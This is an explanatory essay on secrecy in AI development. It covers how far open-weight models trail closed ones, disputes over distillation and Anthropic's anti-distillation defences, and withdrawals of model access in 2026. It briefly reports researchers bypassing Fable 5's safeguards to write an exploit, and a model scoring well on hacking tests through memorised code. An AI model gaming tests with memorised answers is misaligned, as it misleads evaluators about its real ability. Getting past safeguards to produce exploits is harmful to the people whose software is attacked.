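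Physicists faced the misuse problem in 1939 with no product to protect. German chemists had just found that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. If each split released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb would be possible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, feared that Germany would build one first and asked colleagues to keep their neutron measurements secret. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused and published its finding, in March and April, that splitting uranium released several neutrons. The Americans then published their own results.

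The second attempt at secrecy, in 1940, went better. Fermi and Szilard withheld their finding that pure graphite absorbed few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German physicists measured impure graphite, got a discouraging result and relied on scarce heavy water instead, though historians disagree about how much this delayed them. In June, two physicists in California published the discovery of element 93, and British scientists protested. The American physicist Gregory Breit then organised a committee that reviewed uranium papers for journals and held back the sensitive ones. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on fission, concluded that the Americans were building a bomb and wrote to Stalin.

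Voluntary secrecy among nuclear physicists failed in 1939 because one leading group declined to join. It worked better once nearly all the remaining publications appeared in a few journals in one country. AI looks more like 1939, since capable developers in China and elsewhere still publish. Governments have an interest in closing the field. In July 2026, the Trump administration accused Moonshot AI of distilling American models, which means training its own model on their outputs. Moonshot denied it, and several researchers doubted that the accusation was technically plausible. But a company that believes competitors can learn from its model's answers has a reason to make those answers less revealing.

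### What researchers hold back

Companies might keep even safety research secret, although everyone gains if a competitor's model behaves well. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a post by a participant in a training programme for safety researchers, lists several reasons. A reputation as the only safe lab is worth money, especially with business customers. A company that has already solved a problem will be ahead if the law later requires a solution. If a safety technique is too expensive to use, publishing it invites people to ask why the company isn't using it, and publishing a problem without a solution looks bad. Some findings would also make a competitor's model more capable.

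The post also suggests that more mundane reasons may account for most unpublished safety work: writing a good paper takes time, and much practical work isn't novel enough to be worth one. Accounts from staff are mixed. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work went unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that most of its research on the gravest risks was published, while Steven Adler, another former employee, reported meeting resistance when publishing work that drew attention to those risks. Researchers at Anthropic said they were largely free to publish but mindful of the effort it took. These few individual accounts are better evidence that companies keep some safety research internal than of why they do so.

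Evidence of the motive is firmer in the self-driving car industry. In a 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues, which the post describes, people in that industry said companies kept crash data private partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. AI companies have made some effort to avoid this secrecy. In March 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft agreed through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, although the public description of the agreement doesn't seem to cover methods for dealing with them.

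AI may also lead researchers outside the companies to share less. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI staff heard rumours that two of the Millennium Prize problems, mathematical questions with a $1 million prize each, had been solved. They set an unreleased model to work on all those still open, as Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports. According to OpenAI's own account, which Willison quotes, its agents settled the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in about 88 hours, exchanging 2.7 million messages on that problem alone. The proof showed that the equations can break down in finite time, but it also brought a dispute over credit and the unpublished work of outside mathematicians.

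On 8 September, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) argued that AI had made finding a promising problem the scarce part of research. Even a rumour that someone was working on one, he said, could now set off a massive AI effort to solve it before the original project had time to develop. He said mathematicians might respond by "no longer sharing any promising research directions with the broader community", against centuries of tradition. Tao added that AI companies made matters worse by refusing to disclose their failures, because nobody else could tell which problems AI still could not solve. Three days later, Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners published a declaration of protest, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026).

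A mathematician's lead is the time others need to follow up a hint. When they needed a year, discussing a half-formed idea at a conference was fairly safe and often brought useful comments. If they need only four days, the mathematician can lose the whole result by having the same conversation. Mint's *Learning on the job is crucial for certain professions* describes a milder case, in which a young mathematician named Stadlmann published a proof about the gaps between prime numbers and several AI companies announced numerically stronger results within days. By November some mathematicians had begun to share fewer ideas, according to the Vietnamese news report *Nhà toán học hàng đầu phải giấu ý tưởng*, which gives no figures. They also fear colleagues who use AI, so better behaviour by the companies would solve only part of the problem.

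### Who gains from sharing

Companies that stop their researchers from publishing may find it harder to hire them. Scientists build their careers on published work, and Yue (2023), in *I, Google*, cites earlier research suggesting that some accept lower pay to keep the right to publish. Companies can also offer data and computing power that universities lack. Yue examined 3,965 AI researchers who held university and company posts at the same time. The papers they wrote with their company teams received 12 to 44% more citations than those they wrote at their universities, after adjusting for field. A company that lets researchers publish can therefore offer them scientific recognition as well as a salary. But if researchers accept lower pay in order to publish, a rich enough company can offer them higher salaries instead, so this reason to allow publishing probably weakens as revenues grow.

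Companies that sell chips and cloud services have a more durable motive to share. Nvidia earns money when people run models on its chips, whoever made the models, and a free model leaves customers with more to spend on running it. Nvidia is in much the same position as the Cleveland ironmasters, who shared furnace designs partly because they owned the ore. In July 2026, more than 20 companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, urged the US government not to restrict Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia and Microsoft had good commercial reasons to sign, but that doesn't make their argument about competition wrong.

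Developers behind the frontier gain from sharing because they have little lead to lose. In the invented example, a lab with no lead keeps the full $100 million worth of outside improvements. Chinese companies have had an extra incentive, since American export controls limit their access to the best chips and outside programmers can help make their models run well on weaker ones. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor, told GZERO Media that the developer gets an ecosystem it didn't have to build by itself, which is especially useful to a company trying to displace an incumbent. Releasing the weights is enough to attract users and programmers. Publishing the training recipe would mostly help competitors, which may be why so few developers behind the frontier do it.

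### How well the theory fits AI

OpenAI, Google and, for a while, Meta have followed the predicted pattern of sharing early and closing later. The timing fits the arrival of valuable products better than that of a dominant design. The transformer had been the standard design for language models for several years before Google DeepMind tightened its publication rules, and developers still publish improvements to it.

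Bessen and Nuvolari's model fits AI less well. A shortage of chips limits how much AI companies can sell, and human workers, the older alternative, still do most of the work. Under the model, a lab in that position should lose little by sharing. One likely reason labs don't behave that way is that they set their prices against one another rather than against human wages. A customer unhappy with one AI model can switch to another the same day, so even a small lead is worth a lot.

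The theory also fails to explain why OpenAI and Meta started releasing weights again after closing. Wanting to protect a lead would explain it if the models they released don't threaten that lead. A follower that catches up is a harder case for this explanation, because it then has a lead of its own to protect. Moonshot AI nearly matched Claude Fable 5 on one test and still released the weights of Kimi K3 and its successor, though K3's licence already restricts large hosting businesses.

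## How long do AI secrets last?

Open-weight models have recently taken about two to seven months to match the test scores of the best closed models, and up to ten months on tests with private questions. Training recipes stay secret for longer, since a rival can match a score without learning how the other company reached it. Nobody outside the companies can measure how far open models trail unreleased closed models.

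### How to measure the lag

The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot AI published on 4 November 2026. It used the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, on which Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. The lag at release was 64 days, counted from Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5.1, the first publicly available closed model to do as well.

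The lag then grows by one day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Nobody had by 3 December, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind (64 + 29). The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

Anthropic had meanwhile released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368. The 93 days measure only the age of the level that open models have already reached. How long Anthropic's new lead will last is unknown until an open model reaches 368.

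Raschka found that several major open-weight models were roughly two to six months behind at launch: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Ergo. The lag is smallest at launch and grows until the next open model comes out. If every new open model arrived 64 days behind and the next one came 60 days later, people who use only open models would be 94 days behind on average.

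### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI measures the lag with its own index, which combines scores from many tests, and averages the lag over every day in a period. In October 2025 it put the average since January 2023 at three months. In May 2026 it found an average of four months for the year so far.

For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Test scores are noisy, so Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the scores. It used a generous standard, counting an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open model's main score to be strictly higher, the lag rose from four months to six, a bigger change than the one-month difference between the 2025 and 2026 estimates.

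In September 2026, Mozilla used a different method and estimated that open models lagged closed ones by 4.4 months. It used data from METR, a research group that estimates the length of tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a person would need. For closed models this length doubled every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means they could handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as open models could.

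Mozilla also found that the task length for open models was doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Forecasts like this have a poor record. In June 2026, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) extended the trend on one index and predicted that the lag would reach zero around 3 December. When the company repeated the exercise on 18 separate tests, the lag stayed flat at just under five months. Raschka's figure for the lag on 3 December was 93 days.

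Another method gives longer lags. It measures the time between a closed model first passing a given score on a test and an open model doing the same, usually at every 5% step. On 17 tests in the first half of 2026, it gave lags of four to six months where the questions were public and eight to ten months where they were private.

Suppose closed models pass 20% on a test in January, 25% in March and 30% in June, and in October an open model jumps from 15% to 31%. It closes three gaps, which lasted nine, seven and four months, for an average of 6.7 months, even though the closed model it has just matched is only four months old. The average is higher because the method counts the older gaps too. The method also requires a model to pass the mark, whereas Epoch accepts a statistical tie. Some of the extra length may be an error, because testers try more closed models, which makes an early lucky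 score more likely, and because some hosting companies run open models badly.

The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of furniture assembly from photographs. In hacking, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored level with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

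The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2's hacking skills in July 2026, before GLM-5.3 came out. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. But the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before Claude Mythos Preview, which made one of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen.

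Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking skills, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). His estimate was slightly too long for at least one of those skills. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic staff, found that GLM-5.3 was strong at building complete attacks without help, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

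| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Daily average since January 2023, many tests combined | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Daily average from January to May 2026, many tests combined | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| AISI, July 2026 | Two open models on hacking tests | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task completed | 4.4 months |
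| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on hacking tests | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Several major open models on launch day | 2 to 6 months |

Estimates of how far China trails the United States differ from estimates of how far open models trail closed ones, although the best open models are now mostly Chinese. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Early in that period, Meta's Llama models kept the lag for open models shorter than the lag for Chinese models.

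### What the scores leave out

All these estimates count from a closed model's public release, but the company has had the model for longer. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, as they assume, it then took 114 days to release Fable, the version for general use.

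Open developers also hold models back before release, so the lag grows only by the difference between the two holding times. Suppose Anthropic had Fable 5.1 for 114 days before release and Moonshot had Kimi K3.1 Pro for 30. The lag between the two companies would then be 64 + 114 − 30 = 148 days, more than double the 64 days between their public releases. Both holding times are invented, because neither company has to publish the real ones. The comparison also leaves out some models, such as the one that produced OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts in October.

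Public test questions can make the lag look shorter than it is, because training a model on very similar tasks raises its score more than its general ability. Epoch AI reports that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, and thinks open-weight developers may be working harder on the public ones. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 might score higher than Claude Fable 5 on their chosen tests, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work, which they attributed partly to Anthropic's better software around the model.

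A model can also remember an answer from its training. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular found memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful GLM-5.3 runs it examined. GLM-5.3 may do much worse on software it has never seen, so it may be further behind than its scores suggest.

The choice of tests can change the measured gap between open and closed models within weeks. At the start of September, Mozilla found the best open model three points behind the closed leader on Artificial Analysis's main index. By November the gap was 18 points, with Fable 5.2 on 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The gap grew partly because Fable 5.2 was stronger than the previous leader. But Artificial Analysis had also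 revised the index, and Chinese models did slightly worse on tests it had added, such as one that measures how often a model makes things up.

Averages also hide large differences between tasks. Mozilla reports that developers ranked Kimi K3 first in a blind vote on website code. On a test of professional work, Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which means judges would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. On a test of finding several facts in about a million tokens of text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%.

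Matching a closed model's ability, even perfectly, doesn't reveal the company's recipe. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 scored about as well as GPT-4o, a cheaper and faster successor to GPT-4, in tests by Cloutier and colleagues. DeepSeek had developed its own recipe, so nobody needed OpenAI's to build a model that good. But this didn't help researchers find out which books GPT-4 was trained on.

### How the knowledge spreads

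Published papers, like the DeepSeek one that the K2 Team used, spread knowledge fastest because every team can read them the day they appear. Companies can also reveal the direction of their research without explaining their methods. Before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, it had published work on scoring the steps of a model's reasoning and had hired Noam Brown, a researcher known for poker programs that plan ahead. Cloutier and colleagues see both as early signs of what OpenAI was working on.

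Staff who leave take much more than hints with them. California, where most of the leading American companies are, doesn't enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. Former employees can't lawfully take documents, but they know which experiments worked and, perhaps more usefully, which ones failed after months of work. Thinking Machines, led by OpenAI's former technology chief, released Inkling 2 Mini in November 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that it scored 20 on Artificial Analysis's index, the same as Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B from several months earlier. The score doesn't show how much of the result came from experience at OpenAI.

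Sometimes another team works out the method for itself. OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning and its training recipe, but anyone could see that a model did much better at mathematics if it reasoned at length first. DeepSeek released its R1 model 130 days after o1, along with a paper on how R1 worked. DeepSeek had trained a model on mathematics and programming problems, using a program to check its answers and rewarding the correct ones. The model learned to reason at greater length and to check its own work. Other teams could then copy the published method, whether or not OpenAI had used the same one.

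DeepSeek may not have developed R1 entirely independently. OpenAI said at the time that it had some evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. But those outputs didn't include o1's raw reasoning, which would have been the most useful part.

R1 also shows how much a measured lag depends on the tests. By Raschka's measure, DeepSeek took 130 days to match o1's first version. On the tests Cloutier and colleagues chose, R1 was still 12.1 points behind, and DeepSeek closed the gap only with an updated version in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1's release.

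Cloutier and colleagues think this happens in cycles, in which a closed developer jumps ahead with a new kind of model and others work out what it did and reproduce it. They divide the history of language models into three eras and find that in each new era, open models took about half as long as in the previous one to catch the era's first closed model. In the latest era, that of agents that carry out long tasks with software tools, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months.

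Three eras, with boundaries chosen in hindsight, are weak evidence of a trend. An open developer can also catch up with the first model of an era and still trail the frontier. OpenAI and Anthropic have released a new model every 51 days on average in the latest era, compared with every 120 days in the one before, so an open developer can match Opus 4.5 in record time and still be behind several better closed models. This may explain why the catch-up time halved while the average lag reported by Epoch AI grew slightly.

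Stealing the weights could be faster than any of this. Meta let approved researchers download its first Llama model in February 2023, and someone posted the weights online about a week later. Companies guard their best closed models much more carefully, but anyone who stole one would have little reason to announce it.

### The dispute over distillation

A developer can also learn from a closed model by distilling it, which means training another model on its outputs. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms and regional restrictions. The accounts produced more than 16 million exchanges, an average of roughly 670 each, so a single account might not have looked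 unusual. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the line between such copying and standard industry practice is unclear.

People disagree about how much Chinese progress this explains. Tom's Hardware describes a widespread belief that distillation was behind the great leaps of recent years, which several of China's leading developers deny. Moonshot also denied the US government's accusation about Kimi K3 in July. Anthropic can see patterns in its account records that outsiders can't, but it has a commercial interest in the answer, as do the companies it accuses.

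If each of the 16 million exchanges yielded 2,000 tokens (an assumption, since Anthropic gives no figure), they would total roughly 32 billion tokens. The K2 Team pre-trained its models on 15.1 trillion, about 470 times as many. This suggests that distillation on that scale couldn't supply most of what a model knows. It could still help a lot in post-training, where a developer needs far fewer examples but good ones, such as a complete record of a difficult programming task, are expensive.

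Distillation probably shortened the lag for some Chinese companies, but it is unlikely to be the main reason they can build strong models. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro only 64 days after Fable 5.1 came out. To distil Fable 5.1, it would have had to collect the answers, train on them, test the result and release it in that time. It could have used older versions of Claude, but then it would have needed another way to close the remaining gap. Chinese developers have also published designs that teams elsewhere now use, and they could hardly have learned those designs from a chatbot's answers.

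### What could make secrets last longer

Anthropic has since made distillation harder. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports that new defences cut the data that distillers collected by around 90 to 99%. The distillers had mainly targeted the model's reasoning, which is better training material than the final answer because it includes the intermediate steps and corrections.

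KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* describes how the defences work. Anthropic stopped older models, which had weaker protections, from reading the reasoning of newer ones. It trained two classifiers to detect requests meant to extract the reasoning. It also looks for signs that many accounts belong to one campaign, such as similar wording and shared payment methods, and sometimes bans them within two hours. Since 24 September it has charged for some of the requests it blocks, so that repeated attempts cost money. Anthropic says fewer than 0.1% of innocent requests trigger the defences, but some of those will come from paying customers.

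Anthropic measured the reduction itself, on its own service. Distillers may have moved to other companies' models, and an attacker who still gets 10% of a very large collection may have enough data. In the same announcement, Anthropic accused Z.ai of trying to distil Claude while developing GLM-5.3. Z.ai did not immediately respond, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

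The defences will provide some evidence on the wider dispute. If distillation was essential, Chinese models should fall further behind during 2027. Kimi K3.1 Pro came too early to test this. It appeared less than a month after the announcement, so Moonshot could have collected any distillation data it used before the defences were complete.

Chinese companies are also finding it harder to get advanced chips, which makes the effect of secrecy harder to isolate. They had been renting American chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia, but the US Commerce Department has tightened its rules on this. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips, which are much weaker than Nvidia's. Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin R200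 can do 50 quadrillion when running a model.

Tom's Hardware expects these pressures to increase the lag to as much as nine months. That figure is plausible and similar to what private tests already show, but the article gives no calculation for it. Chip controls also work differently from secrecy, because a Chinese team might know exactly how to build a better model and still lack the computing power to train it.

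Open developers could also stop releasing their best work. Alibaba has kept the weights of its larger Qwen 4 model closed after releasing many earlier Qwen models. If Moonshot and Z.ai did the same, open models would fall further behind even if Chinese companies caught up completely.

### A secret from the 1970s

Cryptography offers an older example of how long a discovery can stay secret. Two people who wanted to exchange coded messages once had to agree on a secret key beforehand. With public-key cryptography, anyone can lock a message with a published key, and only the owner of the matching private key can unlock it. James Ellis of the British intelligence agency GCHQ realised in 1970 that this was possible in principle. Clifford Cocks found a practical method there in 1973, and in 1974 Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line.

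GCHQ told the public nothing. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published the general idea and a key-agreement method like Williamson's. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT came up with essentially Cocks's method in 1977. Outsiders found Ellis's idea about six years after GCHQ did, Williamson's about two years after and Cocks's about four years after.

These secrets lasted longer than a typical lead in AI, partly because GCHQ gave no sign that there was anything to find. By contrast, when OpenAI sold access to o1, competitors learned at once that long reasoning worked. A company that used a new training method only on internal models would be more like GCHQ, because its competitors would have no product to examine and wouldn't know what to ask the company.

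AI secrets could last for a longer or shorter time than secrets in cryptography did. Diffie and Hellman needed a good idea and some mathematics, whereas an AI team that rediscovers a method still needs enough chips to use it. But only a handful of academics worked on cryptography in the early 1970s, while thousands of people now work on AI, with AI models to help them. The times also varied widely within cryptography. IBM's researchers knew of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to break codes, by 1974, but academics didn't publish it until around 1990. Other discoveries may still be secret, and any average leaves those out.

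Rediscovery also didn't reveal GCHQ's role. From 1976 anyone could read how public-key cryptography worked, but GCHQ kept its earlier discovery secret until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

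## What do free-software communities lose when the best models are closed?

When the best models are closed, free-software developers can still run open-weight models that trail them by a few months. But they lose control over the best tools, because the owner of a closed model can change or withdraw it. They also get little back from companies that trained models on their code. Some of the other harms people complain about, such as floods of poor contributions, would happen with open models too.

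### Computing on someone else's server

Richard Stallman objected to closed services before today's coding assistants existed. In *Who Does That Server Really Serve?*, he uses the term "service as a software substitute" for using someone else's server to do a job that your own copy of a program could do. Users of such a service can't examine even the machine instructions, which people who run an ordinary proprietary program at least have. They must also send the operator their data, and the operator can change the program without telling them.

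Stallman objects to only some online services, and he offers a test for telling which. If you had free copies of all the programs, all the data you needed and computers of any size, could you do the job without contacting anyone else's computer? If so, it is your own computing and you should control it. Translating a letter is your own computing, but buying something from a shop isn't, because the shop has to take part.

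A programmer who uses a closed coding assistant sends instructions and parts of a project to a model on the company's server, which sends back changes. Nobody else needs to take part, so Stallman's objection applies. A reader of LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, made this point about GitHub's Copilot, an early assistant (IanKelling (2021), in *GitHub is my copilot*). Another reader replied that releasing Copilot's code as free software wouldn't solve the problem, because hardly anyone could afford the machines to retrain it. Stallman's test deliberately ignores cost, so someone who uses a service because their own computer isn't powerful enough has still given up control.

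An open-weight model on your own machine passes the test, at least for running it. A model on a rented server also passes if you choose the software, because Stallman counts such a server as yours. Sending your code to a company that hosts the model fails the test, although you can move to another host and keep the same model.

An operator can change a service quietly. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that users couldn't always see in action. AI researchers protested, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company apologised within days and said it had made the wrong trade-off.

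### How Linux lost BitKeeper

The developers of Linux, the core of a widely used free operating system, once depended on a proprietary tool and lost access to it. By the early 2000s their leader, Linus Torvalds, was struggling to keep up with the changes people sent in. A version-control system records such changes and helps people combine them, but Torvalds hadn't found one he considered good enough. Larry McVoy designed one, BitKeeper, partly to suit him. McVoy's company, BitMover, let free-software projects use it without charge. *BitKeeper goes open source* (Willis, 2016) recounts that the Linux developers adopted it in 2002 and soon found it improved their work a lot.

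Under the free licence, BitKeeper sent a log of the developers' changes to BitMover, and anyone who accepted the licence could not contribute to another version-control system. Some people refused to use BitKeeper. In early 2005 Andrew Tridgell worked out how BitKeeper communicated with its server, so that he could write a compatible program. BitMover responded by withdrawing the free licence from every free-software project.

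In *Linus on the BK withdrawal*, Torvalds (2005) told the other developers that he had spent a month or two trying to settle the conflict, without success. He then wrote a replacement, Git, and another programmer, Matt Mackall, wrote Mercurial for the same reason. Git became so dominant that BitMover made BitKeeper open source in 2016, when McVoy said competing with Git had proved too hard.

In *Thank You, Larry McVoy*, Stallman argued that the kernel developers who used BitKeeper had paid no money for it but had given up their freedom. He thought they had also taught others that nonfree software was acceptable if it was convenient. He gave credit to the people who had kept pressing for a free alternative. That pressure mattered, but it also helped that one very good programmer could write the replacement. A lone programmer can't replace a frontier model, because training one costs far too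 much.

Switching to a competitor is easier now, though. BitKeeper held the history of the whole project, whereas a coding assistant produces ordinary source code that any programmer or other assistant can work on. Anthropic's ban on using Claude to develop competing models resembles BitKeeper's condition, but it mainly affects people who want to build a free replacement.

### Two withdrawals in 2026

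Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered it to immediately cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality that quickly, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

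The government had not published the order when lawyers analysed it in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, so most of what the public knows about the reason for it comes from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find several software flaws and write code that exploited one of them. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

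The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless requests than before during routine coding. This time the company promised to tell users when it blocked a request and passed it to an older model.

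Business disputes can end access too. SpaceX bought Cursor, a popular AI code editor that offers models from several companies, for $60 billion. On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying Cursor, proposed 12 November as the final date and said Cursor would get none of its future models. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it didn't trust SpaceX to obey its terms because other Elon Musk companies had broken contracts with OpenAI.

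OpenAI also sells its own coding tool, Codex, which benefits when a rival editor loses OpenAI's models. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) concludes that access to models has become a competitive weapon, though it adds that programmers could still use supported OpenAI models in Cursor through their own OpenAI accounts. European law offers little help to customers whom a provider drops, because its rules on switching cloud services protect only those who choose to leave, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026).

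Most of the people who lost access in 2005 and 2026 had no part in the disputes. Few kernel developers had tried to reverse-engineer BitKeeper, and ordinary Cursor users hadn't broken any contract with OpenAI. Being a good customer therefore doesn't protect a maintainer from losing access. Having an open-weight model ready is better protection, because nobody can withdraw it. If a project with that fallback lost Fable 5 for 19 days, it would spend them using a model a few months behind. That would be a nuisance if the project's members understand their own code, but it could be much worse if they have let an assistant write more than they can maintain.

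### Should free-software developers use closed assistants?

The Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports free-software projects and enforces copyleft, spent four years on this question. In November 2025 it set up a committee, whose members had come to think that bans alone were no longer a good strategy, as Software Freedom Conservancy's *Facing LLM-gen-AI in FOSS* (2026) recounts. The committee's work led to the Software Freedom Conservancy's *Recommendations When Using LLM-backed Generative AI Systems for FOSS Contributions*, which appeared in June 2026. There are 14 of them, with the most important first:

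1. Support people who reject these systems altogether.
2. Let all contributors decide for themselves, including those whose employers order them to use AI.
3. Don't shun people who use it. A project with a ban should turn their work down kindly.
4. Spend substantial time reviewing AI-assisted work before submitting it.
5. Disclose which system helped, which version, and how.
6. Submit work that nobody has checked only where a project has made a place for it.
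7. Keep the prompts and notes, and archive them as if they were part of the source code.
8. Don't jump to conclusions about whether generated code escapes copyleft.
9. When a model changes a copyleft program, keep the program's licence on the changes.
10. Use copyleft for generated work generally, as the safest choice.
11. Accept proprietary assistants as a strategic compromise where they can greatly speed up free software.
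12. Build systems that are friendlier to free software, if you have the skills.
13. Don't overuse AI or let your own skills fade.
14. Think about whether each use is worth the resources.

The eleventh caused the most obvious difficulty for a software-freedom group. The Conservancy says it detests proprietary tools, but points out that people have used them to write free software for nearly fifty years. It also fears that proprietary programs will get far ahead if free-software developers refuse to use such tools.

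One developer who rejects these systems answered that the advice treats their spread as inevitable and relies too much on individuals behaving well. For instance, contributors have little reason to disclose their use of AI if disclosure makes a project more likely to turn them down. The developer also complained that the Conservancy had considered only software freedom and left out the other harms. The Conservancy limited its scope deliberately and defers to other experts on matters such as the environment.

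Some projects refuse AI-generated contributions. Gentoo, a Linux distribution, banned them in April 2024 over concerns about copyright, quality and ethics. NetBSD, another free operating system, told its developers the next month to presume that AI-generated code was legally tainted and to get approval before adding any. The Conservancy supports leaders who choose a ban, though it doesn't think bans are enough.

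GNU's early history supports both sides. Its programmers used Unix while they wrote a replacement for it, the kind of compromise the Conservancy has in mind. But they were committed to replacing Unix, whereas the Linux developers who adopted BitKeeper told critics they would switch once somebody else wrote something better. The eleventh recommendation is therefore much easier to defend if enough people follow the twelfth.

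Closed models also make the seventh recommendation less useful. Later maintainers can read saved prompts to see what the programmer asked for, but they can't rerun them on a closed model that its owner has changed or retired. They can rerun them on an open-weight model if somebody has kept a copy.

### Copyleft and training data

Copyleft is meant to make sharing reciprocal. AI companies have trained models on a great deal of copyleft code, and the Conservancy considers it apparent that every widely used coding model was trained on it. These companies' closed models can then help write proprietary programs, and under the usual reading of the licences the companies owe nothing in return.

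In March 2026 the Free Software Foundation (FSF) announced that Anthropic's training data apparently included *Free as in Freedom*, a book about the FSF's founder, Stallman. The FSF holds a copyright in the book and publishes it under a copyleft licence for documents. Its statement, quoted in Slashdot's *FSF Threatens Anthropic Over Infringed Copyright*, urges Anthropic and other developers to give users the complete training data, the model, the training settings and the source code. The FSF said it had to choose which disputes to pursue, but that if it joined a lawsuit and found that Anthropic had violated its licence, it would ask for users' freedom as compensation.

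*Bartz v. Anthropic* shows why it would be difficult to apply copyleft conditions to AI training. Authors sued Anthropic over books it had used for training, and the judge ruled that the training itself was fair use, an exception to US copyright. If training is fair use, a developer doesn't need a licence to train on a work, so the conditions of a copyleft licence don't apply to the training. Anthropic still faced claims that it had downloaded pirated copies, which it settled. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* calculates that damages on 482,460 books could have reached $72 billion, at the legal maximum of $150,000 each.

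Keeping a model closed adds a second obstacle, because most copyleft conditions apply only to people who distribute something. If a court decided that a model's weights were a modified version of the works it had learned from, Anthropic could answer that it keeps its weights on its own servers and has never distributed them. Moonshot AI couldn't say that about Kimi K3, because it released the weights. A legal victory for copyleft might therefore mainly burden the companies that share their models.

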